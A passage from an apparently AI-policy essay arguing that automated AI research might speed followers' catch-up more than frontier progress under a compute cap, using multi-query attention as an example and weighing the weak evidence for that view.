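The two rates might not rise equally. If the best methods work only in large training runs, even a very capable AI researcher would need such runs to find and benefit from them. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers first tested it on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, and it became valuable only as models grew. A cap would rule out the larger runs that a similar method might need.

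Followers depend less on large experiments. One run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much compute as a thousand runs of 5 × 10²³, so automated researchers could test many ways to reproduce an old capability in a small model. They could also improve its training data and learn from existing stronger models. The catch-up rate could then rise sharply while the frontier rate rose only a little. In that case, the proliferation buffer would shrink faster than before, even under a policy that held back the largest runs.

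The evidence for this argument is weak. The main experiments on scale used small models, and developers have recently advanced the frontier without record-sized runs. Epoch AI points out that better data, including better environments for reinforcement learning, might raise capabilities without much more training compute. If AI researchers can build those environments, the frontier rate could rise as much as the catch-up rate, even under a cap.
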